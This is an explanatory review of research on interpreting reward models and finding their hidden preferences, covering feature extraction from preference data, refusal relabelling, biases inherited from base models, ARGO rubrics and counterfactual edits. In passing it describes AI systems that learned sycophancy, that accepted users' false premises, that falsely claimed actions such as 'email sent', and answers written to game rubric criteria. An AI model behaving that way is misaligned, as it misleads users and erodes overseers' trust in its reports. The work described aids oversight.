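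In the second step, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference between the answers. A smaller model then checks the description against 300 other pairs, marking which answer in each pair fits it better, or neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's actual values. The researchers generate five descriptions per feature, keep the best one, and drop the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features remain.

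This test is fairly easy to pass. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough. The mean correlation over all features was 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. A description that passes captures something real about the feature but may miss much of what activates it, so Movva and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as a starting point and reading examples with a range of feature values.

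The third step estimates how each feature relates to people's choices, using a logistic regression:

$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $y=1$ means that the person chose answer A, $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Both $z_j$ and $\ell_\Delta$ are in standard deviations. If $\beta_j$ is 0.5, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds that the person chooses A by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, which would raise a 50% chance to 62%. The length term separates a preference for the feature from a preference for longer answers.

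The results are easier to read as changes in win rate. Each change is how often an answer wins when it has more of the feature than its rival, minus how often it wins when it has less, holding length constant. For refusals on LMArena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two chatbots and vote for the better answer, the change is −31 percentage points. The researchers randomly swapped the two answers in each pair, so the refusing answer wins roughly 34.5% of the time and its rival 65.5%.

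### Datasets that contradict each other

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths questions. In most of the datasets, people generally chose direct, relevant answers and preferred lists and headings to plain paragraphs.

Preferences about refusals were much less consistent. LMArena voters disliked refusals more than anything else on the list. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing had a win rate 14 points lower. In PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, fulfilling a harmful request lowered the win rate by 34 points.

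Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so these features do not match exactly across datasets. To compare the datasets more directly, the researchers chose some general features and had an AI judge mark them in 10,000 pairs from each. Answers with flippant jokes won more often on Reddit and LMArena but less often in HH-RLHF. Reddit users preferred answers that took a critical stance and emphasised harms, while raters in Community Alignment preferred answers that didn't.

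Developers often train a reward model on a mixture of preference datasets. If the datasets disagree about refusals, the model's treatment of refusals may depend on how many pairs came from each one. An overseer who saw the disagreement before training could choose which preference to keep.

LMArena visitors usually want what they ask for and vote accordingly, so their votes against refusals aren't mistakes in the ordinary sense. But in the pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, Movva and colleagues found answers that correctly refused toxic requests, while the rival answers often contained unsafe content. A reward model that learned to score refusals low would reproduce the voters' choices accurately. Checking it against more LMArena votes would not reveal a problem, so someone has to decide not to train on these preferences.

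### Correlates of people's choices

The regression finds features that correlate with people's choices but may not be the reasons for them. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, probably because the raters found that emphasis irrelevant to the request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and got an answer about renting or buying second-hand. Another asked for help building a first website and got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters identified as politically centrist or left-leaning.

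Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure the features cause people's choices, but that a model can learn a feature whether or not it does. The sustainability result is therefore weak evidence about the raters, but a useful warning that a reward model trained on their choices might mark down any mention of sustainability, even in an answer to a question about it. Similarly, HH-RLHF raters disliked answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. They may only have wanted help where help was possible, but a reward model could learn from their choices to penalise all expressions of doubt.

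### How much the list explains

Movva and colleagues compared how well the features predict people's choices with how well an ordinary reward model does, which reads the full text. They used AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of "A wins" to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672 over five datasets, and a reward model built from Llama-3.2-3B averaged 0.766.

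| Dataset | Features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The paper's headline figure is that the features recover 67% of the reward model's signal, the average of the last column. Dividing the average gains instead (0.172 by 0.266) gives about 65%. The differences between datasets matter more to an overseer than either figure. The list for LMArena covers nearly everything the reward model could learn to predict there, but the list for HH-RLHF misses most of it. Some of the HH-RLHF loss occurs before the autoencoder, since even the full embeddings reached only 0.647. These embeddings represent the answers without the prompt, and letting the prompt and answer interact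 raised the figure to 0.674.

A second test used explanations that some Community Alignment raters had written for their own choices. An AI judge compared 5,000 of these with the features active in the same pair. It found at least one match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when it was given four random inactive features. The method did not use the explanations, so this is decent evidence that the features pick out things people notice. But the judge was told to ignore direction, so "Does not discuss AI" would count as a match for a rater who liked the discussion of AI. The test therefore gives no evidence about whether the method gets the direction of a preference right.

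Finally, three machine learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 features that significantly predicted people's choices. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful, meaning that someone studying the dataset would want to explore them further. Movva and colleagues rightly call this a basic "sniff test". It suggests that overseers could use the descriptions, but the fidelity scores are better evidence of whether the descriptions are accurate.

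### Relabelling the refusals

Unlike a general complaint about LMArena data, this method identifies the individual pairs responsible. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one. They then trained a Llama-3.2-3B reward model on the edited data and tested it on *RewardBench 2*, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues.

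Before the change, the reward model was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers fairly consistently. After 1,000 swaps it was right on 46.2%, still less than half. The reported safety gain of 37% is the difference between these two accuracy figures, in percentage points. The researchers didn't train a policy with either reward model, so the gain doesn't measure any change in how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. The reward model's accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, such as maths and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

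Swapping labels has a stronger effect than deleting pairs. Suppose a dataset has 3,000 pairs in which exactly one answer refuses, and the refusal wins 1,035 of them, or 34.5%. Deleting 1,000 pairs that the refusal lost leaves it with 1,035 wins out of 2,000, or about 52%, which teaches the reward model almost no preference either way. Swapping the labels of the same 1,000 pairs instead gives it 2,035 wins out of 3,000, or about 68%, a clear preference for refusing. However, the swapped labels record choices that nobody made. An overseer who swaps labels would want to read a sample of the affected pairs first, and check afterwards that the reward model hadn't begun to favour needless refusals.

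The same correction can affect how people compare finished models, since LMArena also uses its votes to rank models publicly. When Movva and colleagues recomputed the ratings with the swapped labels, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Disagreements between raters don't always need to be resolved into a single preference. Most Community Alignment raters preferred lists to paragraphs, but the method estimates that 18% preferred paragraphs. Fitting a separate weight for this feature to each rater, using up to 16 of their conversations, slightly improved predictions of their other choices. An overseer could allow this kind of personalisation for formatting but not for political views.

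### Scoring every one-word answer

*What's in My Human Feedback?* examines the comparisons used to train reward models. Two reward models can learn different preferences from the same comparisons, so even a complete account of that data would not fully describe a model trained on it.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* shows this by having ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, about 128,000 for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2, which is few enough to try them all. The highest-scoring token is called optimal and the lowest-scoring one pessimal. Because the search covers the whole vocabulary, it can find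 preferences that nobody thought to test.

One developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, building one on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE" and its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model gave its highest score to "freedom" and its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

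Words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", also appeared near the bottom. The study compared the reward models' rankings with human rankings from a website where volunteers choose between pairs of items. Among more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked around 200th for the volunteers and around 6,600th on average for the reward models. The volunteers are not a representative sample, but the gap is very large. The researchers suspect the feedback data is responsible, because such words often occur in offensive answers that raters reject, and a reward model may learn to penalise the words themselves.

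Another pattern looks more like a leftover from the base model. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers allowed for how positive or negative the words were. This held for eight of the ten reward models when the question was about the worst thing ever, and for five when it was about the greatest. A language model learns how common each word is during pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text, but using a more common word shouldn't make an answer better.

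The method reveals little about longer answers, where context can change what a word conveys. Movva and colleagues object that its results may not extend to the prompts people actually use. The researchers who used the method also searched for high- and low-scoring sequences of several tokens and found similar patterns, but they could not search these exhaustively.

### Values inherited from pretraining

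The contrast between "love" and "freedom" could be a quirk of one prompt or one developer. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested it more systematically in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency and communion. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. They compared how ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, ranked these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

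On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts the pattern reversed, as it should if the rankings reflect values. The difference was of medium size, with group averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). However, both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

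Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the base models. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so they could check which words Gemma and Llama were more likely to give as answers. They found the difference both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions that had only been pretrained.

They also found a way to express the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. In theory, training a model $\pi_1$ on a reward $r$, with the usual penalty for straying too far from $\pi_1$, produces a model $\pi_2$ that multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

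$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Solving for $r$ gives the reward that would have turned the first model into the second:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt. In practice this ratio is dominated by junk. If a meaningless token has a probability of $10^{-12}$ in one model and $10^{-8}$ in the other, the logarithm of the ratio is 9.2, although neither model would ever produce the token. A word that rises from 10% to 50% gets only 1.6. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which makes the junk token's score practically zero and gives the word a score of 0.48.

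With this measure, they compared every Gemma 2 model with every Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion parameters, for a total of 21 combinations. When measured from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21, and "Love" was always one of the two lowest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary. The gap mostly grew with model size, so a developer can't count on a larger base model from the same family to remove it.

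The most informative experiment trained new reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Other runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, and it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the difference. Even that was not enough for a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion words more strongly than Gemma did.

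Two reward models from another team still showed a wide gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the base model's leanings. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more targeted experiments to know whether it does.

The developers did not choose these leanings, and the raters did not express them. Valuing freedom or love isn't obviously harmful, but a harmful bias could enter the same way. Training pushes a policy towards the highest-scoring answers, so the difference is likely to have some effect on the policy, but the researchers did not train one to measure how much.

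### Why cleaning the feedback may not be enough

A reward model can inherit a bias from its base model even if none of its training labels are wrong. It learns only from differences between the answers in each pair. If few pairs contrast freedom with love, the data provides almost no information about which should score higher, and the reward model can keep the base model's leaning. Correcting labels, as Movva and colleagues did with the refusals, won't help much in that case, because the dataset doesn't measure that preference.

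Training also has less effect on a reward model as it starts ranking pairs correctly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the strength with which a pair pushes its two scores apart equals one minus the probability the model gives to the person's choice. This is 0.5 when the scores are equal, but only 0.018 when the preferred answer is ahead by 4 points, even if the model ranked the answers correctly for the wrong reason.

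The natural remedy is to add pairs that do measure the preference, with labels balanced between the two sides. This should work in principle for an ordinary reward model, because equal numbers of opposite choices pull the two scores together. It can fail with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a language model different political leanings, using survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagree. Further DPO on a balanced set of opinions left each copy close to where it had started. A strongly partisan copy returned to the middle only when a clear majority of the opinions in the data came from the other side. Supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set, by contrast, removed the leaning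 regardless of the starting point.

The DPO result makes sense because DPO scores an answer by how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did. Balanced labels push these scores towards equality, and the scores are already equal if the policy hasn't changed. A reward model's scores are not relative to its base model in this way, so the finding doesn't carry over directly. It does show that balanced data is not neutral under every training method.

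Preferences can also enter through the models that write the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the open model OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back. DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%, although the researchers found no examples of this behaviour in the training data. In about half of the preference pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small model wrote the rejected one. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on only these pairs produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%.

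Blank and colleagues tried to find and remove the pairs responsible, but filtering out as many as 60,000 had little effect. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. This is a difficult case for an overseer with a list of features, since each pair looks harmless and there is no small group of labels to swap. Changing the models that write the answers is more promising, since pairs drawn from a varied pool of models led to much less of the behaviour in the same study.

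To find biases that come from the base model, an overseer can train two reward models on the same preference pairs, starting from different base models, and read the cases where they disagree most. If the training is otherwise identical, the data cannot explain a consistent difference between the two, so these are good cases to send to human reviewers. This comparison will miss any bias that both base models share.

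## Turning a reward model into a written rubric

Reading the cases where two reward models disagree takes time, and the overseer still has to work out what those cases have in common. A written description of which kinds of answers a reward model scores highly would be easier to use. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an OpenAI method for producing one, called Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO). It searches for a rubric that makes an AI judge choose the same answers as the reward model. If the judge's choices closely match the reward model's, the rubric may describe what the reward model has learned.

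Earlier methods tried to explain people's choices with written rules. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) has a language model propose principles that could explain each choice in a dataset, then keeps the ones that best help a judge reproduce the choices. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) takes a similar approach and builds a rubric from as few as 70 examples. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) pairs a crowd's preferences with explicit rubrics, so an overseer can inspect why the crowd preferred an answer. ARGO starts from a reward model instead, so in principle its rubrics can also describe preferences that came from the base model and were not expressed by any rater.

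### How ARGO searches for a rubric

ARGO uses two language models. One writes rubrics and improves through reinforcement learning. The other is a judge that reasons in writing before it compares two answers, and it stays the same throughout. Each round has four steps:

1. The rubric writer drafts several rubrics, usually with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to pairs of answers that the reward model has scored. A rubric's own score depends on how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
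3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the writer so that it produces more rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. ARGO rewrites the writer's instructions to include feedback on what worked and what didn't.

The match is measured on probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the reward model gives a probability $p$ that $y_1$ is better, and the judge gives a probability $q$. ARGO looks for the rubric with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

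$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p, q)\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the reward model says 0.8 and the judge says 0.6, it is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.4)$, or $0.230 - 0.139$, which is about 0.09. Other verdicts on the same pair would give:

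| Judge's probability | Same winner as the reward model? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.09 |
| 0.40 | No | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | Yes | 0.43 |

An overconfident judge can therefore lower a rubric's score more than a judge that leans slightly the wrong way. However, Sodhi and colleagues report accuracy, which measures only how often the judge and the reward model prefer the same answer.

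### What the rubrics revealed

Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on two reward models trained on people's choices between chatbot answers. The raters in Population A were similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, while those in Population B were experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies.

One of the best rubrics for Population A puts relevance first, concrete deliverables such as code, lists, names and steps second, and accuracy fourth. It describes deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". According to the rubric, the reward model also seems to score answers higher when they accept the user's premise than when they question it, and to penalise a refusal to guess when the user hints at speculation.

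The Population B rubric ranks accuracy second, after giving exactly what the user asked for with few extras. Responses lose marks for invented details, false claims to have done something (such as "email sent"), and menus of further options. Refusals should be under 60 words.

If the Population A rubric is right, training on that reward model would push a policy to give users what they ask for, with errors that only a careful reader would notice. It could also make the policy more agreeable, which Sodhi and colleagues compare to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

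ARGO also produced a rubric for a reward model trained on human raters' aesthetic comparisons of web pages. The pages in each pair had the same content but different designs. The rubric put most weight on content quality, layout and typography, and less on whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred a page with broken buttons because its layout was stronger. The model may have learned this from the raters' choices, since a broken button can look like a working one. But a developer who used its score to train a policy that builds whole web pages would put too little weight on whether the pages work.

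### What 76% agreement leaves open

For Population A, the rubrics agreed with the reward model on about 76% of pairs held back from training. When Sodhi and colleagues trained the rubric writer on users' original choices instead, accuracy was about 64%. They think the reward model smooths over noise in users' choices, which gives the rubric writer a clearer target.

That seems plausible, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the post doesn't make clear which labels the 64% was scored against. If they were the reward model's labels, the first group of rubrics had an advantage because they were trained on the same kind of label. If they were users' choices, even an excellent rubric would score well below 100%, since people often disagree with each other. Either way, the gap doesn't show that the first group describes users better.

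A rubric with 76% agreement gives a different winner from the reward model on about one pair in four. Some of these disagreements may not matter much, because the reward model may have been close to 50–50. Others could reflect a strong preference that the rubric leaves out. Sodhi and colleagues don't separate the two, but could by reporting agreement only for pairs on which the reward model is confident.

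Rare preferences are especially easy to miss, because ARGO minimises an average. Suppose a reward model favours any answer that mentions goblins, and such answers appear in one of every 200 pairs. A line about goblins could raise the rubric's agreement by at most half a percentage point, so the rubric writer would have little reason to include it. To find such a preference, an overseer would have to run ARGO on pairs where it comes up often, such as pairs of answers written with the Nerdy personality.

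It is also unclear how much of the 76% is due to the rubric. On one dataset of ordinary human preferences, Findeis and colleagues found that a judge without written principles matched people's choices about as well as a judge with them. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, argue that a rubric should improve on the predictions the same judge makes without it. Sodhi and colleagues don't report how accurate their judge is without a rubric. But accuracy rose during ARGO's training while the judge stayed the same, so the later rubrics must have improved its predictions.

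The missing baseline makes individual lines of the rubric harder to interpret. ARGO rewards any wording that brings the judge closer to the reward model, including wording that corrects the judge's own biases. If the judge normally penalizes small errors much more severely than the reward model does, an instruction to value deliverables despite minor inaccuracies would improve the match, even if the reward model gives accuracy a fair amount of weight. Running ARGO again with a different judge would help show which lines describe the reward model and which only compensate for the judge.

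The judge must also be able to follow a rubric that goes against its default choices. Findeis and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels in a dataset, so that the judge had to choose the answers people had rejected. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without principles and 66% with principles extracted from the reversed data. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles. An accurate rubric can therefore score badly because the judge applies it poorly.

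### Several rubrics can fit equally well

Suppose two rubrics each agree with the reward model on 76 of 100 pairs. If they miss the same 24 pairs, they give the same verdict on every pair. If their misses are independent, they disagree with each other on about 36 pairs, and if their misses don't overlap at all, on 48. The agreement rate with the reward model is 76% in all three cases, so an overseer can't tell from it whether they have found the right description or one of several that fit equally well.

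Findeis and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their own method and compared it to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for very different models fitting the same data about equally well. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) found a clear example when they ran the method twice on PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values, using a different language model each time. The two lists of principles reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of people's choices. One favoured answers that showed understanding of the user's concern and considered relationships. The other favoured answers that invited the user to say more, or that included practical advice about cash flow and maintenance. Reading only one list would give someone a very different idea of what the raters wanted than reading only the other.

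ARGO may be less affected by this, since it searches more thoroughly and its target is less noisy. Sodhi and colleagues also say that the Population A rubrics consistently reward accepting the user's premise, which is better evidence than a single rubric would be. But all these rubrics came from the same search and the same judge, so they could share a mistake.

An overseer can test the rubric's claims directly on the reward model with edited answers, as He and colleagues did for explanations of single verdicts. To test a claim that the model favours accepting false premises, the overseer would use pairs of edited answers in which one accepts a false premise and the other corrects it. If the reward model doesn't favour the answers that accept the premise, that line of the rubric is wrong or too broad.

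Comparing the two populations is harder because they saw different prompts and answers. Sodhi and colleagues say the rubrics differ partly for this reason and partly because the groups' preferences differ. For example, if Population B saw more answers with invented details, its rubric would be more likely to mention them, even if ordinary users dislike them just as much. Scoring one shared set of pairs with both reward models would show where the models differ. Both groups would have to rate the same pairs to show whether the people differ.

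### Simpler rubrics leave more to the judge

The Population B rubrics changed considerably over 1,000 training steps. In the first 200, many had strict rules that capped the overall score. For example, an answer with invented references could score no higher than 3. An example rubric from steps 200 to 599 gave each category a percentage weight, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy, with rules for adjusting the weights on creative or sensitive requests. After step 600, most of the caps and weights disappeared, and the judge had to decide how to combine the criteria.

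Accuracy improved as the rubrics became simpler. Sodhi and colleagues note that the early rules were brittle and easy to misapply. The later rubrics are also easier to read, but they leave out more of what determines the decision, including the weights. Those weights may be the most important part for an overseer who wants to know how much accuracy the reward model would trade for a useful deliverable.

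*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a rubric's result can depend on the weights of its criteria. In its example, a visitor asks how to get to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while answer B recommends one way in at most 12 words. Each answer meets two of the rubric's four criteria. If A's two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and B's have 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes B win by the same margin. Without weights, the rubric doesn't determine a winner, so a judge that picks one has made its own trade-off between the criteria.

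Pan and colleagues also told judges to withhold a verdict whenever the criteria conflicted. Six open models without reasoning still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such cases. Models that could reason first broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. ARGO's judge also reasons first, but it has to give a preference, and reasoning can't recover a weight that the rubric doesn't state.

The published excerpts for Population B contain a conflict of this kind. One criterion requires answers to match the user's language, but a list of the reward model's tendencies allows a mismatch if the answer is fluent and natural. The judge has to decide how fluent and natural an answer must be for the exception to apply.

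To measure how much the method of combining principles matters, Clifford and colleagues kept each list of principles fixed and compared an AI judge that read the whole list with a majority vote over the separate principles. The two gave the same verdict only 73% of the time. The AI judge was somewhat more accurate (64.5% against 60.7%), but Clifford and colleagues attribute some of its accuracy to preferences of its own that are not on the list. With more carefully written principles, agreement rose to 78% and the accuracy gap nearly closed. An overseer could check an ARGO rubric the same way by having the judge score each criterion separately and adding up the scores with fixed weights. A sharp drop in accuracy would mean that the written criteria leave out a large part of the explanation.

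### From reading the rubric to changing the policy

Once a rubric reveals a problem, Sodhi and colleagues suggest collecting new data, retraining the reward model, or adding a complementary reward signal before scaling up reinforcement learning. For the web pages, they propose a separate reward model or evaluation to test whether a page works. For premise acceptance, an overseer could collect pairs in which the user is mistaken and experts prefer the answer that points out the mistake, then retrain the reward model on them. Retraining on the old data would probably reproduce the problem.

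A more direct option is to edit the rubric and train a policy with the judge instead of the reward model. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably such an edit would remove an unwanted preference and improve the policy, and they call for experiments to find out. A fair experiment would compare a policy trained with the original rubric to one trained with the edited rubric. Comparing the edited-rubric policy to one trained with the reward model would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of switching to the judge, which agrees with the reward model 76% of the time when using the original rubric.

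The judge could also have weaknesses that the reward model lacks. Roy and colleagues had a language model write answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. These attacks succeeded 46.4% of the time, and 36.0% of the time after the researchers reworded the criteria to prevent them.

In *RubricOpt*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) added seven words to a 234-token rubric to make its requirement for factual grounding stricter. Starting from the same policy, they continued DPO training on one copy with the old rubric in the prompt and on another with the new one, then removed the rubric for evaluation. The copy trained with the new rubric scored 0.41 points higher on MT-Bench, a test of conversation on which both copies scored between 6 and 7, but slightly lower on three of the four other benchmarks. These general benchmarks don't directly measure whether the policy's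 facts were better grounded, and the feedback behind the edit came partly from the same test questions. The rubric was also only background text during training, while the preference labels stayed the same, so this is weak evidence about a rubric that determines the reward.

The timing of an edit may matter too. The method in *MetaRubric* (2026) keeps revising a rubric while a policy trains on it. Restarting training with the final rubric recovered only 5.0% and 20.7% of the method's gains in two comparisons. The same rubric can apparently be much less useful to a policy that makes different errors.

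*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that edits can work. The researchers turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into a detailed rubric and used 89 of the rubric's criteria in their experiments. A language model ranked sets of answers according to the constitution, and the researchers fitted a weight for each criterion to reproduce those rankings. They could then change a weight, pick the answer with the highest new total from a fixed pool for each prompt, and fine-tune a policy on the selected answers. They did this with the open models Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B.

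For Gemma, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. This fault was visible in the list of weights before any policy was trained. The researchers then penalised sycophancy and asked the policies to rate a text after the user had said they liked or disliked it. The penalty substantially reduced the effect of the user's opinion on the rating in all three models. It also worked on arguments, although the fine-tuning data contained only poems and mathematical solutions.

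Changing the weights on political argument shifted the policies' answers in the intended direction, again including on topics left out of training. Other edits had unwanted side effects. Raising the weight on helpfulness also made the policies more helpful with harmful requests, because the prompts came from cases where the more helpful answer was less safe.

Another experiment gives a reason not to judge a rubric only by its agreement with the original labels. Gaebler and colleagues added increasing amounts of gender bias to preferences about job recommendations. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up much of the bias, while policies trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric had a criterion about treating people differently by gender but no way to record which gender should benefit, so it couldn't easily encode the stereotype. An ARGO rubric can contain any text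 that improves its match with the labels, so it would lack this protection unless someone removed the biased lines.

These results make it more plausible that an overseer could fix an ARGO rubric and get a better policy, but Gaebler and colleagues had an easier task in several ways. They wrote their criteria from a constitution rather than inferring them from a reward model. They changed numerical weights, which have a more predictable effect than new wording, and ARGO's best rubrics had dropped most of their weights. They also chose from a fixed pool of answers. A policy in reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers, some of which may exploit a gap in the rubric that no answer in the pool would have exposed.

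## Finding biases by editing answers

Editing answers can reveal preferences that no rubric mentions, as well as test the lines of a written rubric. The method uses counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one attribute.

Editing an answer can separate the effects of attributes that tend to occur together, such as length and headings, if the edit changes only one of them. Comparing unedited answers is easier but can't do this.

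### Edits that change too much

Editing thousands of answers by hand is impractical, so researchers have language models rewrite them, but the rewrites often change more than intended. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute they had asked it to change. To see how much this matters, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite every review to reverse whether it began with one. A reward model gave one of the reviews with typos a score of −7.6 and its rewrite −5.6. The gain probably came from the corrected typos, but someone comparing the two scores would attribute it to the change in the first letter.

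Their solution is to rewrite the answer twice. The second rewrite restores the original attribute but not the typos, so it is a fairer partner for the first rewrite than the original was. For an answer $y$ that has the attribute to begin with, the estimated effect is

$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y, 0)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $\text{Re}(\cdot, 0)$ rewrites an answer to remove the attribute, and $\text{Re}(\cdot, 1)$ rewrites it to add the attribute. In the example, the second rewrite began with a vowel again and also scored −5.6, so $\delta$ is zero, as it should be. Averaging $\delta$ over many answers gives the attribute's effect on the score.

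The unwanted changes cancel out if they are equally likely in both directions and affect the score independently of the attribute. These conditions don't always hold. A rewriter might lengthen answers when making them formal and shorten them when making them casual, and the estimate would then count the difference in length as an effect of formality. Even so, on several leading reward models, double rewriting gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length biases may mostly be artefacts of such plain comparisons.

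*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses edits to explain individual verdicts. The researchers took a pair of answers, made the higher-scoring one worse and the lower-scoring one better along each of 15 preset attributes, and recorded which edits reversed the ranking. In one case, two reward models preferred an answer that withheld private information about the owner of a phone number. One changed its verdict when an edit made the answer less appropriate or less assertive, among other things. The other changed its verdict only for edits to sensitivity and informativeness, which were a better basis for the same choice. The researchers also found that disrespectful language towards the user could raise a score. The method can only find preferences that involve one of the 15 attributes.

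### A search that proposes its own attributes

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, removed this limit by having a language model propose the attributes. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Their definition of a bias compares the reward model with a stronger AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stands in for people. For an attribute $A$, they measure

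$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_{A=1}) - R(x, y_{A=0})\big], \qquad J(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[J(x, y_{A=1}, y_{A=0})\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y_{A=1}$ and $y_{A=0}$ are versions of an answer with and without the attribute. $R(A)$ is the average change in the reward model's score. $J$ is 1 if the judge prefers the version with the attribute, 0 if it prefers the other, and 0.5 for a tie, so $J(A)$ is the attribute's win rate with the judge. The attribute is a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning that the reward model favours it and the judge does not.

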